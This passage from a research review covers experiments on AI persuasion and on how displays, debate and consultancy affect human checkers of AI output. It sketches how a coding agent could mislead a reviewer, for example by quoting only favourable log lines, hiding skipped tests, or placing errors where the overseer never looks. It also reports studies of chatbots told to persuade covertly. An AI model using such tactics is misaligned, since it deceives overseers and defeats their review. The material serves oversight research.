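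The AI's instructions can matter far more than the switch to conversation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
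| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% |

The difference between the search engine and the neutral chatbot could easily be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade, with the same interface, more than doubled the share of sponsored choices. Warnings and labels made no statistically significant difference. Only 14.6% of the participants whose chatbot hid its intent reported noticing any bias. Hiding its intent lowered the share of sponsored choices by 20.5 percentage points compared with promoting the books openly.

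People are easy to persuade when they are choosing a book. A reader who doesn't mind which of several novels she gets loses little by following a suggestion and has no particular reason to look for a motive behind it. A maintainer reviewing a change has more at stake, because she may have to repair the damage herself if she approves a bad one.

### Voices and faces

Researchers have compared spoken and written AI persuasion much less often. One of the larger comparisons, *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), had 576 people choose between products with more and less packaging in four simulated purchases. Before choosing a second time, some typed to a chatbot about sustainability and others talked aloud with an animated avatar. One of the avatars, an unnamed woman, had the same facts and neutral role as the chatbot. People who talked with this avatar chose 0.4 more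 low-packaging products out of four than those who used the chatbot, but the two groups' environmental attitudes did not differ detectably. The chatbot group chose no more low-packaging products than people who had no conversation.

So the avatar affected choices but had no detectable effect on the attitudes that might drive them. Nobody bought anything, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the face from the effects of the voice or speaking aloud.

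Other findings on the form of messages are mixed. In *Future You* (2025), people talked with an AI version of their older selves, and the text, voice and avatar versions raised their hope by similar amounts. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) cites an experiment by Voorveld and colleagues in which synthetic speech was more persuasive than equivalent text. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), an AI persuaded people in both text and audio, but the audio group had only 24 people, too few for a useful comparison.

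Spoken conversation with an AI can shift opinion even when nobody has told the model to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who talked for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, which had no instruction to take a side, moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough" relative to a control group. The shift was 0.96 points when the model had instructions to hold that view, and 0.38 points in the other direction when it had instructions to hold the opposite view. The experiment had no text version, so it doesn't measure what the voice added.

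The researchers also found that the model flattered people or avoided challenging them in most conversations. Participants found it more persuasive when it did, but their opinions did not change any more than in the other conversations. An overseer may therefore be a poor judge of how much a conversation has influenced her.

### Personal data about the listener

Campaigners have long tried to tailor messages to individuals, a practice called microtargeting. According to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), the main obstacles have been profiling each person and writing for them, and language models may remove both obstacles.

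The gains from personalising messages look small so far. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods: adding the participant's initial opinion and reasons to the model's instructions, training models on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and using those details to select replies. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method gained more than 1 point in any experiment. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for tailored messages. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a model that combined a warm tone with personal context was no more persuasive than one that had neither. The most favourable studies in the *International AI Safety Report* found gains of about 3 points.

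These results may underestimate what an AI could do with information about an overseer. The persuasion experiments tested arguments fitted to a person's opinions and background, but age and party are poor guides to how someone reviews code. A coding agent could learn which files the maintainer opens, which warnings she skips and which errors she has missed before, and a neural interface might add signals of her attention. The liar in a debate has this kind of information if he knows one question that the judge always gets wrong. An agent that knew what the maintainer leaves unchecked could place an error there without making any argument.

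### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A chatbot that people use every day has many more chances to influence them than one in a single survey. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

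1. The first group used the ordinary assistant for eight more weeks.
2. The second used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.
3. The third used the ordinary assistant and then, at the end, had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point in the covert case and 21 points in the open one. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect on support runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so that effect may have been zero.

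The covert group had 92,308 sessions with the assistant, but basic income came up in only about 3.4% of its conversations. Four in ten people never encountered the topic, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give it more chances to come up. When it did, the sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation, so the channel carried very little persuasion despite its ample capacity.

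Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who encountered the covert arguments moved by only 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The arguments' rarity therefore doesn't fully explain why the overall effect was small. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but they moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time. This is some evidence against the worry that many small nudges add up to a large effect, at least when the nudges are this brief and infrequent.

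A side experiment suggests that the assistant can persuade users who don't know it is trying to, but only if they are talking about the topic. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

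An overseer and an AI are nearly always discussing something the AI could try to persuade her about. Every summary a coding agent sends is about work it may gain from having approved, so it doesn't have to wait for a chance to raise the subject. In that respect, the overseer is more like a participant in the open conversation than one in the covert eight-week experiment.

Compared with users of the ordinary assistant, people in the covert persuasion group rated theirs as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to keep using it. But an overseer whose organisation has chosen an AI for her can't switch to another as easily as a consumer can.

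### Paid quizzes with right and wrong answers

Opinions about policy can't be scored as right or wrong, so these experiments measure how far people moved, not whether they ended up mistaken. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* describes quizzes that measured both. In the first study, 888 people answered ten two-option questions and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person paid to persuade them. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be unhelpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

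| Quiz takers' partner | Correct when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude therefore helped more than the human persuaders when it argued for the right answer and did more harm when it argued for a wrong one. Claude argued for the right answer on half the questions, and the people it advised averaged 68.8%, slightly below those who worked alone. If people responded in the same way to a different mix, Claude would have had to argue for the right answer more than about 55% of the time to improve on working alone, since 0.553 × 82.4 + 0.447 × 55.1 ≈ 70.2.

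This break-even point shows why an overseer cannot decide whether to listen to an adviser based only on how persuasive it is. The same persuasive skill raised accuracy by 12.2 points or lowered it by 15.1, depending on which side Claude had to take.

Quiz takers grew more resistant to Claude's persuasion as they went on. At first, they followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about one point with each question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People followed its wrong advice 1.6 points less often with each question, while how often they followed its right advice hardly changed. After people had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. A similar experience with a human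 partner made no difference. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people can learn something about an adviser's reliability within ten questions.

A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 found a similar decline. DeepSeek was more successful than the human persuaders at winning support for wrong answers, but not for right ones. The data on human persuaders came from the earlier study, so participants were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human.

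People can also defer to an AI on questions they feel sure about. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), assistants arguing for a wrong answer got participants to agree 29% of the time, although participants' average confidence in their original answers had been 95%.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's persuasiveness to the claims it makes, while the quiz researchers point to its wording. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14, but in the quiz researchers' analysis, Claude's use of extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" predicted persuasion more reliably than length did. In the debater experiments of 2026, the AI models used fewer such words than their human rivals and still won. The explanation based on claims has better support, because Hackenburg and colleagues cut the AI's output and saw its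 effect fall, whereas the quiz researchers only observed how each persuader wrote.

### From survey volunteers to overseers

The people in these experiments were mostly paid volunteers with no duty to check anything, so AI persuasion could affect a maintainer reviewing code either less or more than it affected them.

Access to independent evidence should weaken the persuasive effect most. The quiz takers could not look anything up, while a maintainer can open the changed file or run the tests. She can test a claim that a function rejects empty passwords in a minute, whereas an economist may need months to test a claim about the effect of a tax. She can also look up how the agent's earlier changes turned out, and she has a reason to resist persuasion because she may be responsible for whatever goes wrong. Expertise probably offers less protection, since Parasuraman and Manzey found automation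 bias in experts too.

An overseer may also be easier to persuade than a voter. Most people have views about taxes or immigration, but a maintainer often has no opinion about a new change until she reads the agent's summary. She may have dozens of changes to review, while participants in the debater experiments typically spent 14 minutes on one issue. An agent rewarded in training for winning approval may also have had far more practice at that than any model in these experiments had at changing political opinions.

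Limiting the length of messages could deprive an overseer of some of the AI's help. The restricted AI persuaded people less, but they also felt they had learned less from it. If it had been arguing for a correct conclusion, being less persuaded would have left them worse off. None of these experiments compared long and short messages from both honest and deceptive advisers, a comparison an overseer would need before setting a limit.

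Approval is also a yes-or-no decision, so a modest change in opinion can reverse it. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation moved attitudes by only about half a point on a five-point scale, but that changed support for the monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Shifts of that size matter most when people are nearly undecided, as a maintainer is when reviewing a code change they already had doubts about.

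## Experiments on what an AI assistant should show a human checker

An AI that argues for no side can still mislead a checker, because it is sometimes wrong and she may not notice. Experiments with such assistants test which parts of their output help people catch their mistakes. As in the paid quizzes, an AI's influence helps people when the AI is right and hurts them when it is wrong, so the most useful studies report the two cases separately.

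### From cockpit gauges to explanations

Psychologists first studied this problem in automated systems for aircraft and industrial plants. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students watched the gauges of a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed more of the events it failed to announce than students without it, and many followed its instructions even when the gauges contradicted them. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training did not remove the risk of accepting a wrong one. In both experiments, people could check the aid against independent evidence but often did not.

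Researchers later hoped that explanations would help, since a person who sees bad reasons might reject the advice. Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports that explanations made people follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. This happened even when humans had written the explanations.

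In another 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tried "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they can follow the advice, for example by having them decide for themselves first or wait for the explanation. Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people also followed correct advice less often. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an overseer's satisfaction with a display is a poor guide to how well it works. In code review, asking the maintainer for a verdict before she sees the agent's summary would also show how often the summary changes her mind.

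### Nine ways to show a fact-check

Researchers at Google DeepMind made the most detailed comparison of displays. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used 1,918 sentences from answers that the chatbot Gemini had given to real users. Specially trained raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for fact-checking, worked in five steps:

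1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence about each claim.
3. It selected quotations from the results, which software checked were word for word.
4. It explained what the quotations implied about each claim.
5. It gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. The assistant judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while people recruited online and working alone were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than people were. A sensible organisation would hand these sentences to a human.

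Jain and colleagues then divided raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different selections from the assistant's output. All ten groups could do their own research online. The table gives their accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for the displays that differed most.

| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
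| Search results | no detectable change | no detectable change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposed outputs, one for each verdict | no detectable change | no detectable change | 64.9% |

(One caption in the paper gives the unaided average as 69.3%. The statistical appendix gives 67.3%, which is the figure that fits the two cases. The 45% is also a calculation, since 0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × 45 ≈ 69.8.)

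Only the display with search results and quotations raised average accuracy by a statistically significant amount. It was also significantly better than the opposed outputs and the bare verdict with a confidence score, but its lead over the other displays could be due to chance. Quotations helped raters when the assistant's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong, raters did much worse than they did alone.

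Showing raters more material did not by itself help them. Those who saw only search results took the longest over each sentence and showed no detectable benefit. The assistant's choice of quotations may therefore have helped raters, presumably by saving them from searching through the results. The two opposed outputs contained about twice as much text as the next longest display, so raters may have stopped reading. The assistant had also not been trained to argue both sides, and its two outputs could not answer each other, as debaters can in a full debate.

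### Why average accuracy can favour the wrong display

Suppose the accuracies in the table stayed the same however often the assistant was right. If it is right on a share *a* of items, reasoning and verdicts produce a higher average than quotations alone when

86*a* + 45(1 − *a*) > 79.3*a* + 64(1 − *a*),

which happens when *a* is above about 74%. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the fuller display would give an average of 84.0% and the quotations 78.5%. Yet checkers would judge only 45% of the assistant's wrong cases correctly with the fuller display, compared with 64% with quotations. A team that chose its display by average accuracy would pick the one that lets more of the AI's errors through.

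The calculation is only an illustration, because the sentences an assistant is confident about are probably easier for people too. But Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays worked better than quotations on sentences where the assistant was more confident. As assistants improve, tests of average performance will tend to favour showing the verdict, even though an overseer is needed mainly when the verdict is wrong.

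### Practice and pay

Jain and colleagues also tested a combined system, which accepted the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise took a majority vote of the raters. The combined system was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotations, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. However, the two sets of ratings were collected at different times, and the later round was open to people who had already practised.

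A third round suggests that practice explains much of the difference. By then, unaided raters judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and the full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The combined system reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations. A display that helps a new reviewer may therefore have no effect a few months later, or make her less accurate.

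Paying raters for accuracy did not solve the problem either. In separate groups, raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were right. On the sentences that the assistant got wrong, unaided raters did better with the bonus than without it (67.1% compared with 61.4%). But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters.

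### Wrong explanations with convincing quotations

An earlier and much smaller experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern. Eighty people each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Some participants saw ten Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search program. Others saw a verdict and short explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had written from those passages.

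| What people saw | ChatGPT's explanation right | ChatGPT's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations and 73% with passages. Explanations were faster to read, taking about a minute per claim compared with two and a half for passages. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they were not telling them apart.

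Participants often wrote that an explanation convinced them because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Giving them the passages as well did not clearly help. When the explanation was wrong, participants who saw both were 43% accurate, compared with 54% for people who saw the passages without ChatGPT's verdict. With only 16 people in each group, that gap is uncertain, but it fits the later DeepMind result that showing a verdict can reduce the benefit of showing evidence.

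Explanations for both sides reduced both the harm and the help, much as opposed outputs did in Jain and colleagues' study. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for games won. The supporting explanation repeated this, while the refuting one correctly gave his rank as fifth. A reader who saw only the explanations could not tell which was true.

When people who saw only the explanation still rejected a wrong one, their most common reason (40.7%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then listed facts that supported the claim. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so their wrong explanations may be harder to catch by reading alone.

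### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Not all explanations increase over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people accept wrong advice when checking it takes about as much effort as doing the task themselves. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, most of whom had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

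In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no detectable difference. In large mazes (50 squares wide), it reduced over-reliance, because following a coloured line was much easier than solving the maze. When people instead saw the same route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), they accepted wrong suggestions as often as they did with no explanation, because they had to trace the list onto the maze to find the mistake. In a small exploratory test, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit.

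Paying 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent also reduced over-reliance. This differs from what Jain and colleagues found with their bonus, perhaps because the tasks were different. People can always tell whether a route crosses a wall if they look at the maze carefully enough, but studying an AI's reasoning about an obscure fact more carefully may only make the reasoning more familiar.

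Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only so far as they let people verify the AI's answer. Software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, for example, may list the factors that weighed most in its prediction, but that doesn't show whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed verification, and found only five where it did. In all five, people and the AI together did better than either alone. They also did better together in three other cases, but there people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did just as well. Two of those three results came from Bansal's experiments.

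Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known, so the match is less impressive than a prediction would have been. They also note that an explanation may let a person check only one kind of answer. If the highlighted route goes through a wall, the checker can tell that this route fails but can't conclude that the maze has no way out. In code review, a maintainer can easily check an agent's claim that a test fails if the agent names the test and gives the command to run it. If the agent says that nothing else in the software depends on the function it deleted, the maintainer may have to search the whole project.

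### Confidence scores and evidence panels

A confidence score takes up almost no space and could help a checker decide where to look. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how detailed such scores should be. They randomly divided 192 people into four groups and gave them eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The others saw the same text with a single uncertainty score, a diagram scoring each reasoning step, or shading that showed the model's uncertainty about each word. Everyone could open links and search the web.

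Word-by-word shading made people agree with the AI more often. The single score and the diagram didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did fewer searches and opened fewer links, possibly because they relied on the scores instead of checking for themselves. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays differed in both appearance and how their scores were produced, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of detail. But it shows that a display meant to encourage caution can reduce the use of independent evidence.

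In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants checked news claims on a dashboard that showed an AI's verdict and its certainty, with the source documents one click away. Depending on their group, they also saw no real explanation, an explanation of the verdict or an explanation of the uncertainty. In all three groups, people most often named the source documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which seems to report the same experiment, found that the type of explanation made no difference to people's confidence in their decisions.

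In early trials of the dashboard study, which had no time limit, people often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study the AI's influence, so they added a five-minute limit and asked participants to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Reviewers with a long queue face similar time pressure.

Links can also reassure people who never open them. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants over-relied less on answers that listed sources, although they opened any of the sources only 22–28% of the time. The researchers had chosen reliable sources, but an AI that listed unreliable ones might get the same benefit.

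*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a trial of warnings in which 400 people saw a permanent disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words or advice that only hinted at the answer. Each measure reduced over-reliance in some settings, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Explanations can raise confidence without improving accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, but the explanation left them more confident.

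### Harder questions, and conversations with deceptive AIs

Quotations suit fact-checking unusually well because a sentence from a good source can settle whether a claim is true. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of tasks, with 1,886 questions that included science problems, long stories, logic puzzles and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and 420 people recruited online answered them unaided. On a test set that left out one nearly solved group of questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the human answers was right 49.9% of the time.

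The researchers tested assistance on questions where the AI was least confident. One display showed the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 of these questions, average human accuracy rose from 28.4% without the display to 38.3% with it, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. On the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly, human accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the 76 it got wrong, human accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

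Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, because people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when its answer was wrong. But their accuracy on those questions was no lower than it had been without the display. People working alone had been right about fewer than one in five of those questions, so accuracy had little room to fall. The raters in the DeepMind study had been right about 61.5% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, so a wrong verdict from the AI could lower their accuracy much more. Only 46 people used the two-answer display, so a modest harm or benefit could have gone undetected.

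The other method was to split each question into about nine smaller ones. The AI answered those where it had high confidence, people answered the rest, and the AI combined the results. This helped when a question needed several separate facts. On 20 such questions, the method got 55% right, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI alone.

Splitting each case into smaller questions produced no correct judgments on the 17 transcripts, where the task was to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI alone judged 14 correctly, and the unaided majority judged nine correctly. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini divided the case into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, with none about the tutor's behaviour. Wei Dai had worried that overseers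 who see only pieces of a task would miss what matters in the whole. Here the AI also chose the pieces, so people could not make up for what it left out, however well they answered the questions.

The transcripts also reveal a problem with the combined system from the DeepMind study, which depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong so that people receive the cases that need review. On the deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. A team that sent people only the uncertain cases would leave many of the AI's mistakes unreviewed.

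### Quotations from an assistant that takes sides

In these experiments, quotations and passages that people could check tended to help them without making them much worse when the AI was wrong. Explanations with verdicts, which people could read but not check, pulled them towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. This is a reason to show an overseer test results and source documents before any argument about what they mean. The experiments are weaker evidence about an AI that aims for a particular verdict, because none of the assistants that advised people was trying to mislead them.

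The quotations in the DeepMind study were only partly independent evidence. The assistant could not change their wording, but it wrote the search queries and chose which passages to show. Its training rewarded good fact-checks, so its choices usually helped the rater. Jain and colleagues still warned raters that the quoted material could be untrustworthy, insufficient or irrelevant.

A coding agent that gained from approval could exploit the same freedom. Suppose the server's log records that 412 tests passed and that the six tests of session expiry were skipped. The agent quotes only the line about the 412 tests and links to the log. Software that checks quotations would find nothing wrong. The maintainer might trust the quotation more than a summary in the agent's own words, and if she behaves like the people who saw lists of sources, she will usually not open the link.

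Researchers could test how much protection quotations give by repeating the DeepMind comparison with an assistant told to get false sentences accepted, but still limited to real quotations. If people judged the false sentences much less accurately than they did alone, the benefit of showing quotations would depend on the assistant's honesty. The maintainer can protect herself by opening the whole log or running her own search, but then she loses some of the time the quotations were meant to save.

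## Experiments with advisers who argue for a fixed or hidden side

Researchers have also tested advisers that aim for a particular verdict. In experiments on debate and consultancy, the judge knows that each AI is arguing for an answer, but people in experiments on hidden goals think they are getting ordinary help.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

The early debate experiments mostly used questions about long reading passages. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer them. In 2023 Michael and colleagues instead let the debaters read a passage that the judge could not see, and judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy. Khan and colleagues ran similar debates between language models in 2024, and judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

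Later that year, Kenton and colleagues tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and coding, with AI judges that could see everything the debaters saw. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this history as a sign that some of the earlier benefit came from retrieving evidence rather than from checking answers better. A line quoted from a hidden passage gives the judge new information, like the revealed pixel in the cat-and-dog game. An overseer who can already see the whole code change gains less from that kind of debate, unless she has no time to read it.

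### Ten discoveries and 507 people

The largest recent experiment with human judges had no hidden text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. The 507 participants were not experts, and the researchers told them not to look anything up. In the basic version, each person went through four steps:

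1. They chose between two general claims, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound.
2. They chose between two specific claims on the same topic and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. One pair asked whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or gave up on them after exploratory research.
3. They read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of at most 100 words, or they questioned a single copy that argued for one of the claims.
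4. They chose between the specific claims again and gave a new confidence rating.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Average confidence after | 67.9 | 73.4 |

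The improvement after debate was statistically significant. The switches are more informative than the averages. Debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of people, but consultancy misled more. Going by the percentages, 18 of the 41 people who were right before consultancy gave up the right answer, compared with 4 of the 38 who were right before a debate. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. People could ask the consultant questions, but this did not protect them, and they came away more confident than the people who had read a debate.

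The debate result is still modest. Random guessing would be right half the time, and a group of 92 people guessing would do at least as well as these judges about 9% of the time. The debate group also started below 50%, so its score would have risen even if everyone had answered at random the second time. Carro and colleagues chose obscure topics and aimed for equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, sometimes removing people at random from the larger group. The starting accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how often a real overseer is right before hearing any advice.

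Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which again could be due to chance.

People who were confident after reading a debate were right more often than the rest. Among those who had read a debate on the question they were answering, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 74.0% of those with confidence of at least 75. A team could act on the confident verdicts and send the others for further checks. This would be unwise after consultancy, where confidence rose by 16 points without any gain in accuracy.

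### Juries of people and juries of models

Carro and colleagues also sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's votes. The majority was right in 62.5% of the groups. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised this to 65.3%, the best result with human judges.

The gain from simple voting is about what Condorcet's theorem predicts. Of the people who answered a question after reading a debate on it, 58.6% were right, and a majority of three independent jurors with that accuracy would be right 62.8% of the time. But weighted voting was right in only 44.4% of groups where most members began with the false general belief, compared with 86.1% where most began with the true one. Discussing the debate in a chat room barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

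Weaker AI models gained less from debate when they acted as judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (possibly by chance) and the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew many of the facts already.

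Panels of AI judges mostly followed their majority. The researchers instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the true general belief and others the false one, then had them deliberate in groups of three. A lone dissenter gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time and the wrong answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 18.7% for the right answer and 25.8% for the wrong one. This reversal was clear only in panels of seven, and the mixed panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not be the cause. Still, the result is consistent with the concern that copies of one model make a poor panel.

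### Is the consultant a fair comparison?

In such experiments, researchers assign the consultant an answer to argue for, and about half the time that answer is false. Average accuracy could hardly rise, because if the consultant sways people equally toward true and false answers, the gains and losses cancel, however useful its honest advice is. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy, in which the AI chooses what to argue for. An AI that usually believes the right answer would then usually argue for it.

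Which version is the fairer test depends on how the AI behaves. Open consultancy represents an AI that makes honest mistakes, while assigning a side represents one that would defend bad work as readily as good work, which is the main worry in oversight. The experiment by Carro and colleagues shows the danger of relying on the second kind of adviser, but not that a single adviser is useless.

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, using AI models in every role. A strong model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its answer. In debate, a critic then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The researchers scored the judge by averaging its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

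Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic made no detectable difference in the other two.

In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, had done its own checking in 67–82% of those from consultancy, but in only 16–31% of those with a critic present, because it mostly summarized what the two sides had argued. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But people in the medical-question experiment also searched less often when they could see a diagram of the AI's uncertainty, so an extra source of advice may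 replace checking for human overseers too.

### Advisers that conceal their aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advisers on people who, unlike a debater's listeners, did not know to look for the other side. The 233 participants faced hypothetical choices about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. They rated the options before and after talking with an AI. One AI had instructions to help the user, another had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a list of psychological tactics.

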